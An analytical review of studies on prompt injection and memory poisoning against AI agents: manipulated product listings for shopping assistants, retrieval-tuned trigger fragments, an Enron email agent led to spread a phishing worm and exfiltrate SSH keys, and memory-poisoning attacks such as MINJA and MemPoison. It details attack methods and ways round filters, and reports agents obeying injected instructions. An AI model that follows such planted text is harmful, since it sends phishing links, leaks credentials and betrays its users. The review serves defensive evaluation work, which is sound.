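Yin and colleagues compared a frozen context with an end-to-end test, using a shop with dozens of similar products. The attacker is a seller who adds text to a product listing so that an AI shopping assistant will recommend it. Earlier papers had reported success rates of around 80 per cent for the strongest such attacks, but they gave the edited listing directly to the model, where it faced much less competition than in such a shop.

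The data came from Amazon's ESCI collection, in which people have labelled how well products match search queries. Yin and colleagues kept queries with at least 40 labelled products and drew 200 for each of two retrievers, the word-based BM25 and a dense retriever, which compares vectors. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, reranked ten listings, then received the top five as the generator and recommended three of them to the customer.

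For each query, they first ran the system without an attack, then attacked the listing that the reranker had placed tenth. Only the top five listings reach the generator, so the assistant could not recommend this one unless the edit moved it into the top five. They then repeated everything with the sixth-place listing, which was just below the cutoff.

Yin and colleagues tested seven attacks. The instruction override adds the same fixed command to every listing. CORE-review, CORE-reason and TAP use a language model to write and revise persuasive text. RAF, SRP and STS are gradient-based, meaning they use the target model's internal calculations to choose a string of words or word fragments. These three need full access to the model, which they had in these tests.

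Their frozen context keeps the edited listing in the original's place among the ten candidates but still runs the reranker, which most earlier studies left out. In the end-to-end test, the software reindexes the edited listing and the retriever scores the new text.

Three yes-or-no indicators track the listing through the system. Retrieval survival means it is among the ten candidates. Reranking exposure means it is among the five that reach the generator. Generation success means its title appears in the recommendations. The table gives the results for listings that started in tenth place, as percentages of queries, with BM25 before the slash and the dense retriever after it.

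| Attack | Retrieved, end to end | Success, frozen context | Success, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 50.5 / 68.0 | 41.0 / 46.0 | 12.0 / 17.5 |
| CORE-review | 89.5 / 95.0 | 51.5 / 58.5 | 46.5 / 47.0 |
| CORE-reason | 91.0 / 98.5 | 44.5 / 54.5 | 48.0 / 59.0 |
| TAP | 89.5 / 87.0 | 57.0 / 56.5 | 39.5 / 41.0 |
| SRP | 74.0 / 79.5 | 2.0 / 2.5 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| RAF | 78.0 / 75.5 | 1.5 / 2.0 | 2.5 / 1.5 |
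| STS | 66.5 / 76.0 | 2.0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 |
| Average | 77.0 / 82.8 | 28.5 / 31.5 | 21.4 / 24.0 |

The instruction override's success rate fell the most, from 46.0 to 17.5 per cent with the dense retriever. The loss occurred before the generator, because only 25.5 per cent of the edited listings reached it end to end, compared with 73.5 per cent in the frozen context. Each success rate is the product of three factors: the share of edited listings retrieved, the share of those that reached the generator, and the share of those that the generator recommended.

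Frozen context: 1.00 × 0.735 × 0.626 = 0.460

End to end: 0.680 × 0.375 × 0.686 = 0.175

The last factor, the share of listings that the model recommended once they reached it, went from about 63 to about 69 per cent in the realistic test. The second figure rests on only 51 listings, so the difference could easily be chance. The overall success rate fell entirely because fewer listings reached the model. Someone who saw only the two success rates might wrongly think that the model had resisted the attack better in the realistic test.

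Even the 63 per cent is an imperfect measure of compliance, because the generator names three of the five listings it receives and a listing picked at random would appear 60 per cent of the time. A listing that normally ranks tenth would probably be named less often on its merits, but the comparison lacks the control needed to check this, in which an unedited tenth-place listing goes straight into the top five.

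TAP shows the same pattern more sharply. With BM25, the share of queries in which a TAP listing reached the generator fell from 59.5 to 40.5 per cent. Success fell with it, even though the generator recommended almost every TAP listing it received, in 39.5 per cent of all queries.

The gradient-based attacks succeeded at most 2.5 per cent of the time in both tests. They had already failed in the frozen context, so the table doesn't support blaming retrieval for what Yin and colleagues describe as an end-to-end collapse. The retriever found at least two thirds of them, but they mostly failed to move from tenth place into the top five.

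CORE-reason became more successful end to end because its text repeats the customer's query, which helps the listing in the search. On the 55 queries in both samples, it was also the only attack for which the choice of retriever consistently mattered.

The frozen context seems much less misleading for listings that start in sixth place. With the dense retriever, average success rose from 31.4 per cent in the frozen context to 34.1 per cent end to end, and CORE-reason rose from 55.0 to 75.5 per cent. With BM25, the average fell only from 34.3 to 32.0 per cent. The instruction override still succeeded less often end to end with both retrievers, and no gradient-based attack exceeded 6.5 per cent in either test. The paper concludes that earlier protocols substantially overstated how well the attacks work. That is right for the instruction override, but the frozen context understated CORE-reason's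 success rate at both starting places.

### Why reranking can help the attacker

Reranking can raise an attack's success rate instead of filtering out the attack text. Yin and colleagues gave the generator the same ten candidates in the retriever's order, in the reranker's order, and in the reranker's order with only the top five included. Reranking alone raised the average attack success rate by 16.5 percentage points. Cutting the reranked list to five then lowered it by 4.6 points.

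Reranking helps the attacker because this reranker is a language model. It reads all ten listings to order them, including the attack text, so a command to rank a product first can work on the reranker as well as on the generator. In the frozen context, the instruction override moved listings from tenth place to about fourth on average, so keeping only the top five made almost no difference to its success rate. The same cut lowered TAP's success rate by 17.0 points because the reranker often left TAP's listings between sixth and tenth.

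The study by De Stefano and colleagues used a different kind of reranker, small models that score each passage for relevance and are not built to follow instructions. Two of the three barely changed the attack results. The third reduced successful attacks but also halved the system's performance on ordinary questions. Results for one kind of reranker are therefore poor evidence about the other.

The position of the attack text matters too. Yin and colleagues swapped each edited listing between sixth and tenth place in the input, kept the other eight listings in place, and ran the reranker and the generator separately on the same ten listings. The next table shows results for the four stronger attacks on listings that had started in tenth place, averaged over both retrievers. The end-to-end column averages the earlier results.

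| Attack | Reranker places it in the top three: sixth → tenth in the input | Generator alone recommends it: sixth → tenth in the input | Success, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 31.2 → 66.2 | 13.0 → 11.0 | 14.7 |
| CORE-review | 43.5 → 61.5 | 40.2 → 30.2 | 46.7 |
| CORE-reason | 42.8 → 58.8 | 39.2 → 30.5 | 53.5 |
| TAP | 40.0 → 57.8 | 86.5 → 77.5 | 40.2 |

Moving the listing to the end of the input made it more successful with the reranker but less successful with the generator, even though both were the same model. Yin and colleagues link this to two known tendencies. Language models often overlook material in the middle of a long input, which would favour the last listing over the sixth when the model ranks them all. Models that make recommendations also tend to pick items near the top of the list. The experiment shows that the effect of position depends on the task,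 but it doesn't isolate the cause.

The edited listing's position may also explain part of the fall in the instruction override's success rate. The frozen context always put that listing last among the ten, where the reranker promoted it most. In the end-to-end test, the retriever determined its position, and the share of retrieved listings that reached the generator dropped from 73.5 to 37.5 per cent. Some of the frozen context's high success rate could therefore come from where the tester happened to put the attack text.

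The generator-only test is the closest in the paper to a fully isolated test. With the listing in tenth place, its success rates are lower than the end-to-end rates for three of the four attacks, but nearly twice as high for TAP. Part of the difference arises because the generator chooses three listings from ten when it works alone and three from five in the full system. The rest depends on how well each attack works on the retriever and the reranker, which a generator-only test cannot measure. CORE-reason, for example, succeeded 30.5 per cent of the time against the generator alone and 53.5 per cent of the time in the full system.

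These numbers come from one model family and one domain. Yin and colleagues point out that deployed systems may also rewrite the user's query, personalise the search, draw on memory of earlier conversations, call tools or moderate the output, and that any of these could strengthen or weaken an attack. Real shops can also rank products by ratings and sales, which a seller can't easily fake by editing a description.

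The choice of targets affects the success rate at least as much. Every attacked listing already ranked sixth or tenth for the query, so the success rates apply to customers searching for something like that product. The supplier's email would start in a similar position only when an employee asked about a closely related subject, and it would start far lower for most questions put to the mailbox assistant.

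### Guard models on the attacks that get through

Many deployed systems have a guard, a separate model that checks text for attacks. Yin and colleagues tested three existing guards on the edited listings. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 detected the instruction override and STS well, with F1 scores of 0.956 and 0.806, but it scored 0.005 on CORE-review and zero on CORE-reason. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard also missed nearly all of the CORE listings and raised many false alarms.

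Evaluating a guard on its own can overstate how much it protects the deployed agent. The two attacks Prompt Guard 2 caught most often were one that retrieval and reranking had already stopped in most cases and one that hardly ever worked. All three guards missed nearly every instance of the two attacks with the highest end-to-end success. Averaging Prompt Guard 2's detection rate over the seven attacks would credit it for blocking text that seldom reached the generator anyway.

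Yin and colleagues then trained Prompt Guard 2 further on listings from 104 of the queries. Its average F1 rose to 0.969 on a test set with equal numbers of edited and clean listings. In the full system, where about nine clean listings accompany each edited one, its F1 was 0.812, and about 29 per cent of the alarms were false. The paper attributes this to the larger number of clean listings rather than to a greater tendency to flag them. The test queries were new to the guard, but its training had included all seven attacks, so the high scores are weak evidence of how well it would detect a new attack.

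## What happens when the attacker writes for the retriever

In most of the tests so far, the attacker wrote for the model and left retrieval largely to chance. An attacker who expects a similarity search can also write text that the search is likely to retrieve. Chang and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) measured how much this helps, first with the retriever alone and then with complete agents.

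In this attack, each planted document combines the attack text with a trigger fragment, a short string of words added only to get the document retrieved. The attacker plants one document for each question and cannot read the rest of the store or look inside the retriever or the model. But the attacker can send text to the system's embedding model and see the resulting vectors, which requires only a customer account if the embedding model is commercial.

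### Retrieval with and without a trigger fragment

The first experiment used 11 collections of documents on subjects including medicine, finance and fact-checking, all from BEIR, a standard benchmark for search systems. For each of 100 questions per collection, Chang and colleagues planted one document and recorded whether the retriever included it in the five it returned. The attack text ordered the model to answer "Yes" to every question. When the attack text had no trigger fragment, the retriever never returned it in any collection.

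That zero applies to attack text that has nothing to do with the question. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues planted false statements about the subject of each question. Even without a trigger fragment, the retriever returned these statements for 46 per cent of questions in one collection, 56 per cent in a second and every question in a third. The supplier's email discusses invoicing, so it could be retrieved when an employee asks about invoices, even if its sender knows nothing about retrievers.

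Adding a trigger fragment made even the unrelated text easy to retrieve. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the planted document ranked in the top five, by fragment length in tokens.

| Collection | Documents | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 7.9 | 35.3 | 74.0 |
| ArguAna | under 0.1 million | 1.8 | 16.6 | 77.5 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.17 million | 0.4 | 7.6 | 87.6 |
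| FiQA | under 0.1 million | 31.6 | 73.4 | 97.8 |
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 7.0 | 48.8 | 98.6 |
| FEVER | 5.4 million | 10.2 | 62.4 | 99.8 |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 11.4 | 80.4 | 100 |
| DBPedia | 4.6 million | 45.8 | 91.4 | 100 |
| SCIDOCS | under 0.1 million | 24.0 | 78.2 | 100 |
| SciFact | under 0.1 million | 77.8 | 98.6 | 100 |
| NFCorpus | under 0.1 million | 94.0 | 100 | 100 |
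| Average | | 28.4 | 63.0 | 94.1 |

Ten tokens were enough for a retrieval rate above 97 per cent in eight of the 11 collections. (The paper's text gives the ten-token average as 95.6 per cent, but the figures for the separate collections average 94.1 per cent.) The older, simpler method of copying the user's question into the document worked less well, with a retrieval rate of only about 20 per cent in ArguAna. Tuning a fragment for OpenAI's small embedding model cost about 21 cents per question.

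### Why a similarity search allows this

Let q be the question, a the attack text, t the trigger fragment and E the embedding model. When the retriever returns five documents, the planted one gets in if

sim(E(q), E(t + a)) > s₅(q)

where s₅(q) is the similarity between the question and the fifth-closest legitimate document.

The left side doesn't depend on the store, so an attacker who has guessed the question can compute it offline for one candidate fragment after another and keep the best. The search works because the embedding model compresses the whole document into one vector, so a few well-chosen words can move that vector towards the question without any change to the attack text. The similarity score does not separately measure whether the document answers the question. Chang and colleagues also found that a fragment tuned for one attack text could be reused with others, raising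 their similarity to the question from around −0.1 to as much as 0.76.

In theory, the attacker's task can be very hard. For two simple kinds of embedding, Chang and colleagues prove that deciding whether any short fragment can reach a given similarity is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. But an attacker doesn't need the best possible fragment, and the experiments show that finding good ones takes few resources.

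The paper calls the right side of the inequality "corpus competition". Suppose an employee asks about late invoices, and the fifth-closest email in the mailbox has a similarity of 0.70 to her question. A planted email that scores 0.75 enters the top five. It would stay there even if the company added a million emails about office parties and server maintenance, because the threshold would still be 0.70. It would drop out if the company added five emails about late invoices that scored 0.80.

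The results fit this account. Retrieval was perfect in NFCorpus, where the fifth-closest document had an average similarity of about 0.64. In MS MARCO, competition averaged 0.82 for questions where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. Collection size had no clear relation to the outcome. FEVER, with 5.4 million documents, was almost as easy to attack as the smallest collections.

The questions and collections compared here may differ in other ways too. A more direct test would add relevant documents to one collection and see whether the retrieval rate falls. De Stefano and colleagues did something close to this. When they added correct documents to their collection, the attack succeeded less often. Size can still matter indirectly, because a larger mailbox often contains more emails on any given subject.

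### What could keep the planted document out

Chang and colleagues tuned each fragment to a known question, while a real attacker has to guess what users will ask. When the researchers reworded the questions, retrieval stayed above 90 per cent in eight collections but fell to about 68 per cent in MS MARCO and 44 per cent in TREC-COVID. Tuning the fragment to several wordings at once made up the loss. An attacker therefore needs to guess the subject of a question more than its phrasing, and can send a separate email for each likely subject. However, the rewordings all kept the original meaning, so the test didn't measure how often a fragment would be retrieved for an employee's other questions.

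The attacker also has to know, or guess, which embedding model the system uses. On FiQA, a collection of questions about finance, all eight embedding models tested returned the planted document for at least 90 per cent of questions when the attacker had tuned the fragment to the same model. Fragments tuned to one model and used against another had mixed success:

| Embedding model under attack | Retrieved when the fragment was tuned to a different model |
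|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0–30% |
| Contriever | 20–40% |
| Voyage 3.5 lite | 30–60% |
| GTE ModernBERT | 40–60% |
| Four Qwen models | 60–100% |

The Qwen range includes fragments tuned to other Qwen models, and those fragments transferred well. All of these rates are multiples of ten, so each may be based on as few as ten questions.

Chang and colleagues call the vulnerability "universal rather than model-specific", which is true of their eight models when the attacker has access to the right one. The claim may not hold for other attacks. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested attackers with full access to the retriever and found that their success varied substantially with the retriever, the dataset and the attacker's budget.

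The software that prepares documents for the index could also disrupt a fragment by accident. With OpenAI's embedding model, a fragment tuned for the start of a document was retrieved 80 per cent of the time there and almost never when it began 20 tokens later. A system that adds a sender, date and subject line to each email before indexing it might shift the fragment that far. This is weak protection, since the move made little difference with most of the other models, and fragments tuned for the end of a document were still retrieved 60 per cent of the time with OpenAI's. Splitting the document could disrupt the attack more by separating the fragment from the attack text.

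Trigger fragments often read like nonsense, so one possible defense is to filter out text with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Planted documents had an average perplexity of 154.1, compared with 46.6 for clean ones, but a simple change to the planted text lowered its average to 14.4. Chang and colleagues conclude that such filters fail once the attacker adapts. That holds for a filter that flags only high perplexity. They did not test one that also flags unusually low perplexity, which might catch some of the altered documents because their average is far below that of clean ones.

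The largest gap is that every experiment used vector similarity alone, with no keyword search and no reranker, which can filter out attack text or, as Yin and colleagues found, promote it. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that a simple mixture of keyword and vector search blocked every gradient-based attack using pairs of documents in its experiments, but the attacker that Chang and colleagues assume has no access to gradients. The same mixture might also stop a string of odd words that only the embedding model scores highly. It would probably be less effective against a planted email that also repeats the user's question, because keyword search favors text that shares words with the query.

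### Retrieval at 100 per cent, obedience at 53

Chang and colleagues next passed the retrieved documents to 12 open-weight language models and counted how often the planted text made the model answer "Yes". They excluded questions that the model answered "Yes" without the planted text. With a ten-token fragment, the retriever had always returned the planted text in both HotpotQA and DBPedia, but the attack succeeded for about 53 per cent of questions in HotpotQA and 93 per cent in DBPedia, averaged over the models. Two of the models followed the planted instruction only 10 per cent of the time in HotpotQA.

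The attack text was the same in both collections, so the difference must come from the questions, the legitimate documents retrieved with it, and the trigger fragments. The difference also weakens the paper's claim that nearly any model can be "reliably hijacked" once the text is retrieved. A test that pasted this attack text into a single invented context could have produced a figure near either end of the range.

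### An agent that searches Enron's email

For the main experiment, Chang and colleagues built an email assistant on one employee's mailbox from the Enron archive, a standard research collection of the American energy company's internal messages. The assistant ran on GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini and could search the mailbox, look up contacts, send email and run Python code. The researchers had a language model write ten questions from the mailbox's contents, such as how to correct errors in recorded deals, and planted one malicious email for each question.

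The attacker's goals included turning the agent's outgoing email into a worm, which would carry a phishing link and a copy of the attacker's instructions to the next reader. Other goals were to send a phishing link to all of the user's contacts and to run a script that steals an SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. The script read a test key and sent it to an address on the same machine, so the experiment did not test whether a company firewall would have blocked the transfer.

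In the "ideal" baseline, the attack text alone was assumed to be in the agent's context already. In the other three conditions, the agent had to find the planted email by searching. The email contained the attack text plus the user's question, a ten-token trigger fragment, or both. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Model and goal | Already in context | Question added | Fragment added | Both added |
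|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini: copy the worm | 83 | 46 | 46 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini: email all contacts | 47 | 64 | 58 | 84 |
| GPT-4o-mini: run code | 4 | 18 | 26 | 22 |
| GPT-4o-mini: run code, several agents | 54 | 56 | 42 | 36 |
| GPT-4o: copy the worm | 1 | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-4o: email all contacts | 100 | 99 | 92 | 98 |
| GPT-4o: run code | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o: run code, several agents | 58 | 56 | 72 | 80 |

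In the baseline, where the attack text was already in context, GPT-4o-mini ran the attacker's code in 4 per cent of runs. When it had to find the email itself, it ran the code in 22 to 26 per cent of runs with a trigger fragment. A tester who used only the baseline would have underestimated this risk by a factor of five or six. The same tester would have overestimated the risk from the worm, because copying fell from 83 per cent in the baseline to between 46 and 64 per cent when the model had to find the email. The baseline was about right for GPT-4o and mass emailing.

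Retrieval explains very little of this. With a trigger fragment, the search returned the planted email in at least 98 per cent of cases for every goal. Multiplying the baseline's compliance rate by the retrieval rate therefore predicts about 4 per cent for code execution and 83 per cent for the worm, and both predictions are badly wrong.

Retrieval did matter when the attacker had added only the user's question to the worm email. GPT-4o-mini's searches then found the email 63 per cent of the time. The attack succeeded 46 per cent of the time, which implies that the model copied the worm in about 73 per cent of the cases where the email was retrieved. When the attacker had added only the trigger fragment, the email was always retrieved, but the model copied the worm only 46 per cent of the time. A company would need different defences against the two attacks, even though their success rates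 were the same.

Some attacks that counted as failures still did harm. One goal was to make the agent answer "Yes" to the question, which never worked in more than 16 per cent of runs. In one failed run that Chang and colleagues reproduce, the agent noticed that the email contained instructions, reported them to the user and declined to give her the figures she had asked for.

### Why compliance changed

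The most obvious difference between the conditions is the text of the emails. The baseline email contained only the attack text, whereas the retrieved emails also contained a string of odd words, the user's question or both. An email that opens with the user's question may look like an answer to it. A string of odd words could make the model less likely to follow the instructions after it, or make those instructions seem less like an attack. The experiment did not include a condition that put the complete planted email, including the added text, directly into the context. Such a condition would help show how much of the change came from the wording and how much from the search.

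Agents often rewrite the user's question before they search, which can also change the context. In one logged run, the user asked how many deal discrepancies occurred each day and what the most common types were, and the agent searched for "deal discrepancies report". A different query can return different legitimate emails and change the planted one's position in the list. Rewriting is probably also why adding the user's question was less reliable than adding a tuned fragment, since the attacker had copied a sentence that the agent did not search for.

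Chang and colleagues suggest that adding both pieces works best because the agent is more likely to act on an email that is more similar to the query. Similarity was highest in that condition, but the fragment alone already got the email into the top five almost every time, so any further benefit must come from a higher rank or from the wording. Neither explanation accounts for all of the results, because for GPT-4o-mini the same kind of fragment was associated with more code execution but less copying of the worm.

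When several agents share the work, compliance also depends on how they pass it on. In the multi-agent system, an orchestrator assigned tasks to other agents that searched the mailbox, wrote code or ran it. As a single agent, GPT-4o had run the attacker's code in 2 to 4 per cent of runs. In this system it did so in 72 per cent with a trigger fragment and 80 per cent with both additions. (The paper's abstract gives "over 80%".) Chang and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because the agent running the code never sees the malicious email or the user's question. It receives a script from another agent with a request to run it. In the log of one such run, the orchestrator passed the script on as an IT department requirement.

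Most of that increase also appears in the baseline, where GPT-4o's rate went from 2 per cent with one agent to 58 per cent with several. So a tester could have found most of the danger without a search, as long as the test included the other agents. The attack text differed slightly between the two systems, since the multi-agent version specified which agent should run the code, and this may account for part of the difference. Realistic retrieval didn't always make the multi-agent attack stronger. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate fell from 54 per cent in the baseline to 42 per cent with the fragment and 36 per cent with both additions.

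### How much weight the agent figures can bear

Ten questions repeated five times make 50 runs for each figure. Some reported rates, such as 77 and 83 per cent, can't come from exactly 50 yes-or-no results, so those figures must be based on a different number of runs. If the runs were independent, the rise in GPT-4o-mini's code execution from 4 to 26 per cent would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The rise from 58 to 80 per cent for GPT-4o with several agents would be about two and a half standard errors. The rise from 58 to 72 per cent would be only one and a half, which chance could easily produce.

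The true uncertainty is larger, because the five repetitions reuse the same ten questions. All ten concern one employee's deals, brokers and trading records, and the attacker knew each question in advance. The evidence that a baseline can mislead in either direction is fairly strong for GPT-4o-mini, but the sizes of the errors would probably change with another mailbox or set of questions.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024. In the developers' own tests described earlier, recent models follow injected instructions far less often, so the success rates in the table are a poor guide to agents built on those models. The retrieval results do not depend on the language model's age, because the model does not help rank the documents. If a company replaced GPT-4o with a current model and kept the same vector search, the search would return the attacker's documents as often as before.

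## How attack text gets into an agent's memory, or does not

One b3 snapshot starts with a poisoned entry that the benchmark's designers wrote into a personal assistant's memory. In a deployed agent, the memory system writes the entries, and it may never store the attack text.

### Four ways an entry gets written

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes four channels through which agents save information to memory. The channels differ in what triggers the write and in who decides what to store.

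| Channel | What triggers the write | Who decides the content | In the mailbox example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text in the context that tells the agent to save something | Whoever wrote the instruction | The supplier's email tells the assistant to remember an outside address for invoices |
| Standing policy | Any incoming content, which the model checks against a rule in its system prompt, such as to save useful information | The model, judging what fits the rule | The email mentions the address as a fact, and the model finds it useful |
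| Compaction | A system limit, such as a full context window or the end of a session | The model, following a prompt that tells it how to summarise | A long email thread repeats the address, and the summary keeps it |
| Experience to procedure | A feature of the task just done, such as a new workflow or a correction by the user | The model, judging that the steps are reusable | The assistant finishes a task that involved the address and saves the steps as a skill |

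The attack text has to contain an instruction only in the explicit channel. In the other three, it can be a plain statement that the model selects for storage. The attacker may not have to supply the harmful entry at all. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that learns rules from the attacks it observes. After a real attack, the defence can write a rule that stops the attack but also blocks legitimate work from then on.

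### The same model in two agents

The paper on write channels also introduces MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks in settings such as email, web pages and files. The researchers ran it on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with their default prompts and memory settings. Both agents used the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B.

In each case, the agent does a task that involves reading the attack text. After the session, a judge model searches the memory store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The researchers then start a new session with a related question and check whether the agent's response follows the instruction.

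The paper reports that, on average, 50.46 per cent of instructions got into the store (the attack success rate) and the agent later followed 41.05 per cent of those (the retrieval success rate). Each figure is the mean of two very different averages, one per agent. The table gives percentages.

| Attack | Channel | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: followed, if stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: followed, if stored |
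|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to save something | Explicit instruction | 18.25 | 44.23 | 42.67 | 86.33 |
| Command that takes effect once the user says "yes" | Explicit instruction | 67.89 | 13.79 | 76.00 | 92.76 |
| Claim repeated across the input | Compaction | 45.10 | 11.31 | 85.17 | 69.86 |
| False fact | Standing policy | 8.33 | 5.93 | 64.50 | 42.12 |
| Invented record of a past task | Standing policy | 31.67 | 11.72 | 73.33 | 35.45 |
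| Malicious step in a new skill | Experience to procedure | not supported | not supported | 58.33 | 61.67 |
| Average | | 34.25 | 17.40 | 66.67 | 64.70 |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack gives the share of all cases in which the attack worked from start to finish. That share averages about 5 per cent on OpenClaw and 43 per cent on Hermes. Multiplying the two published averages instead gives 21 per cent, which is wrong for both agents.

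Both agents used the same language model, so the model can't explain this gap. The researchers attribute the gap to the agents' software. Hermes has a looser rule about what to save, and it compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing one setting at a time.

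In its email, Slack and web cases, MPBench also skips the step where the agent fetches the attack text with a tool. The tester instead places the text beside the user's question, in a block labelled as untrusted outside data. The storage rates therefore apply only to text that has already reached the model, and the label might make them lower than they would be in a real mailbox.

### MINJA and the nearly empty memory

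The attacker in MPBench is an outsider who can only supply content for the agent to read. Some earlier studies gave the attacker more access. AgentPoison (2024), for example, puts malicious records directly into an agent's memory or document store, and the attack works when a later question contains a trigger phrase. Such a test can show what a poisoned record does, but not whether anyone could get it into the store.

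Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed that assumption in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users, such as a hospital assistant that looks up patient records. The agent saves past questions with the reasoning it used to answer them, and retrieves similar questions as worked examples when it answers new ones. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a false claim that A's data are now filed under patient B. Over several questions, the attacker shortens the claim until the saved question looks ordinary. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent may copy the saved reasoning and look up patient B.

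Across six combinations of agent, model and dataset, the agent produced the intended reasoning for an average of 98.2 per cent of the attacker's queries (injection success) and repeated the malicious reasoning for an average of 76.8 per cent of the victim's later questions (attack success). The medical and question-answering agents save every record, so injection success means the reasoning was stored in their memory. The third agent, a shopping assistant, saves only tasks the user is satisfied with.

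In these tests, the medical agent's memory started with four records and the other agents' memories started with none. Dong and colleagues then mixed the attacker's 10 or 15 questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones, none of which mentioned the victim. The attacker's records were the only ones about that patient when the victim's question arrived.

Dong and colleagues partly tested how much this mattered by varying the number of harmless questions. On the hospital dataset MIMIC-III, attack success fell from 68.9 per cent with 25 harmless questions to 31.1 per cent with 100. It fell much less on a second hospital dataset, from 95.6 to 88.9 per cent, and hardly at all in the online shop. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in MIMIC-III are short and look alike even when they concern different patients, so records about other patients can displace the malicious ones.

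Sunil, Sinha and colleagues re-examined the attack in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026). They cite the original claims as over 95 per cent injection success for all agents and datasets, and over 70 per cent attack success on most datasets. In the results of Dong and colleagues, average attack success exceeds 70 per cent in three of the six combinations. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues first ran the attack on an empty memory, then on one with six legitimate records, two of them about the victim. They also varied how many records the agent retrieved. The table gives attack success in per cent.

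| Model | Empty memory, 3 retrieved | Six records, 3 retrieved | Six records, 5 retrieved | Six records, 10 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62 | 6.67 | 20 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.94 | 0 | 13.33 | 27.27 |

Six legitimate records were enough to stop most of the attacks. Retrieving more records restored some of the attack's success, because malicious records then entered the context alongside the legitimate ones. Raising the number of attack questions from two to four made no significant difference.

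Injection success also fell for GPT-4o-mini, from 100 to 26.67 per cent. Sunil and colleagues say this happened because the agent was less likely to select the malicious records for its context. If so, the figure measures selection more than storage and isn't comparable with the original 98.2 per cent. With Llama, injection success stayed near 100 per cent while attack success fell to zero.

These results come from a small experiment with a weaker version of the attack. It used one pair of patients and one question about the length of a hospital stay, with 50 wordings of the false claim. The rates of 6.67 and 26.67 per cent equal 1/15 and 4/15, so they may come from as few as 15 trials. The agent also compared questions by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other, which penalises any malicious record that still contains the added claim. Dong and colleagues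 used embeddings for most of their tests and gave the attacker many more questions.

Sunil and colleagues infer that the attack would be very hard in a real hospital system with millions of records. The number of records alone doesn't support this, because the malicious record competes with the legitimate records closest to the question, as in the document collections that Chang and colleagues attacked. A patient with a long history would have many such records, but a newly admitted patient might have none.

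### What a pasted memory leaves out

A tester can avoid the write stage altogether by adding a line to the prompt under the heading "memories", stating that the user wants invoices sent to an outside address. In a real system, that line would first have to get through some or all of the following steps:

- **Extraction.** The memory system picks out what seems worth keeping and may ignore the line or save only part of it.
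- **Rewriting.** It may summarise the line and lose the words that a later search would have matched.
- **Deduplication.** It may merge the line with an existing entry about the supplier, or discard it as a repeat.
- **Rejection.** A rule, a filter or the model itself may refuse to save it.

Systems combine these operations in different ways, which is why Yang and colleagues assume no particular form for the write in their benchmark.

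*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* measures part of what a test misses when it puts attack text directly into an agent's memory store. The researchers tried four attacks on four memory systems, using 100 cases. A later search returned the attack text 93.1 per cent of the time when they inserted it directly, and 77.9 per cent of the time when the memory system wrote the entry itself.

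Many attacks failed before any search of the memory. The memory system preserved the attacker's aim in 59.4 per cent of cases, but in only 47.3 per cent after the researchers had tuned the text for retrieval. Tuning text for retrieval can therefore make an attack less likely to succeed when a memory system rewrites the text first. An attacker can also tune for the whole process. The researchers' own attack, developed on local copies of complete systems, survived being written to memory in 76.1 per cent of cases.

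In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well earlier attacks work when a system selects what to store. They built a personal, a medical and a financial agent, each with 2,000 harmless memories, and usually injected one poisoned entry through a single exchange. They compared a store that keeps text word for word with A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, which extract and rewrite it. For a fair comparison, they changed AgentPoison so that it also had to enter through conversation.

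Each cell of the table gives two percentages, averaged over the three agents. The first is the share of attempts in which the system stored both the trigger and the malicious content. The second is the share of later questions containing the trigger where the agent's answer followed the malicious content.

| Attack | Word-for-word store | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content with no trigger | 100 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 99 / 0 |
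| AgentPoison | 100 / 55 | 44 / 15 | 63 / 1 | 22 / 1 |
| MINJA | 100 / 27 | 60 / 18 | 68 / 2 | 29 / 7 |
| MemPoison | 100 / 95 | 99 / 90 | 97 / 80 | 96 / 93 |

AgentPoison's success rate falls from 55 per cent with the word-for-word store to 1 per cent with LangMem or Mem0. Wang and colleagues found three reasons. AgentPoison's trigger is a string of words unrelated to the rest of the text, so the extractor may drop it as noise. If the extractor keeps the trigger, it may save it separately from the malicious content, and a later search finds only the trigger. Rewriting can also change the trigger so that it no longer matches the question. MINJA is less effective because it depends on a chain of reasoning, which the extractor can shorten or break up.

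The first row shows that the memory systems saved almost all harmful content when it came as an ordinary statement, so they were not filtering it out. They lost the odd wording that older attacks needed to get the content retrieved. MemPoison, Wang and colleagues' attack, avoids this by making the trigger look like a name and tying it to the malicious content in one sentence, which extractors tend to keep whole.

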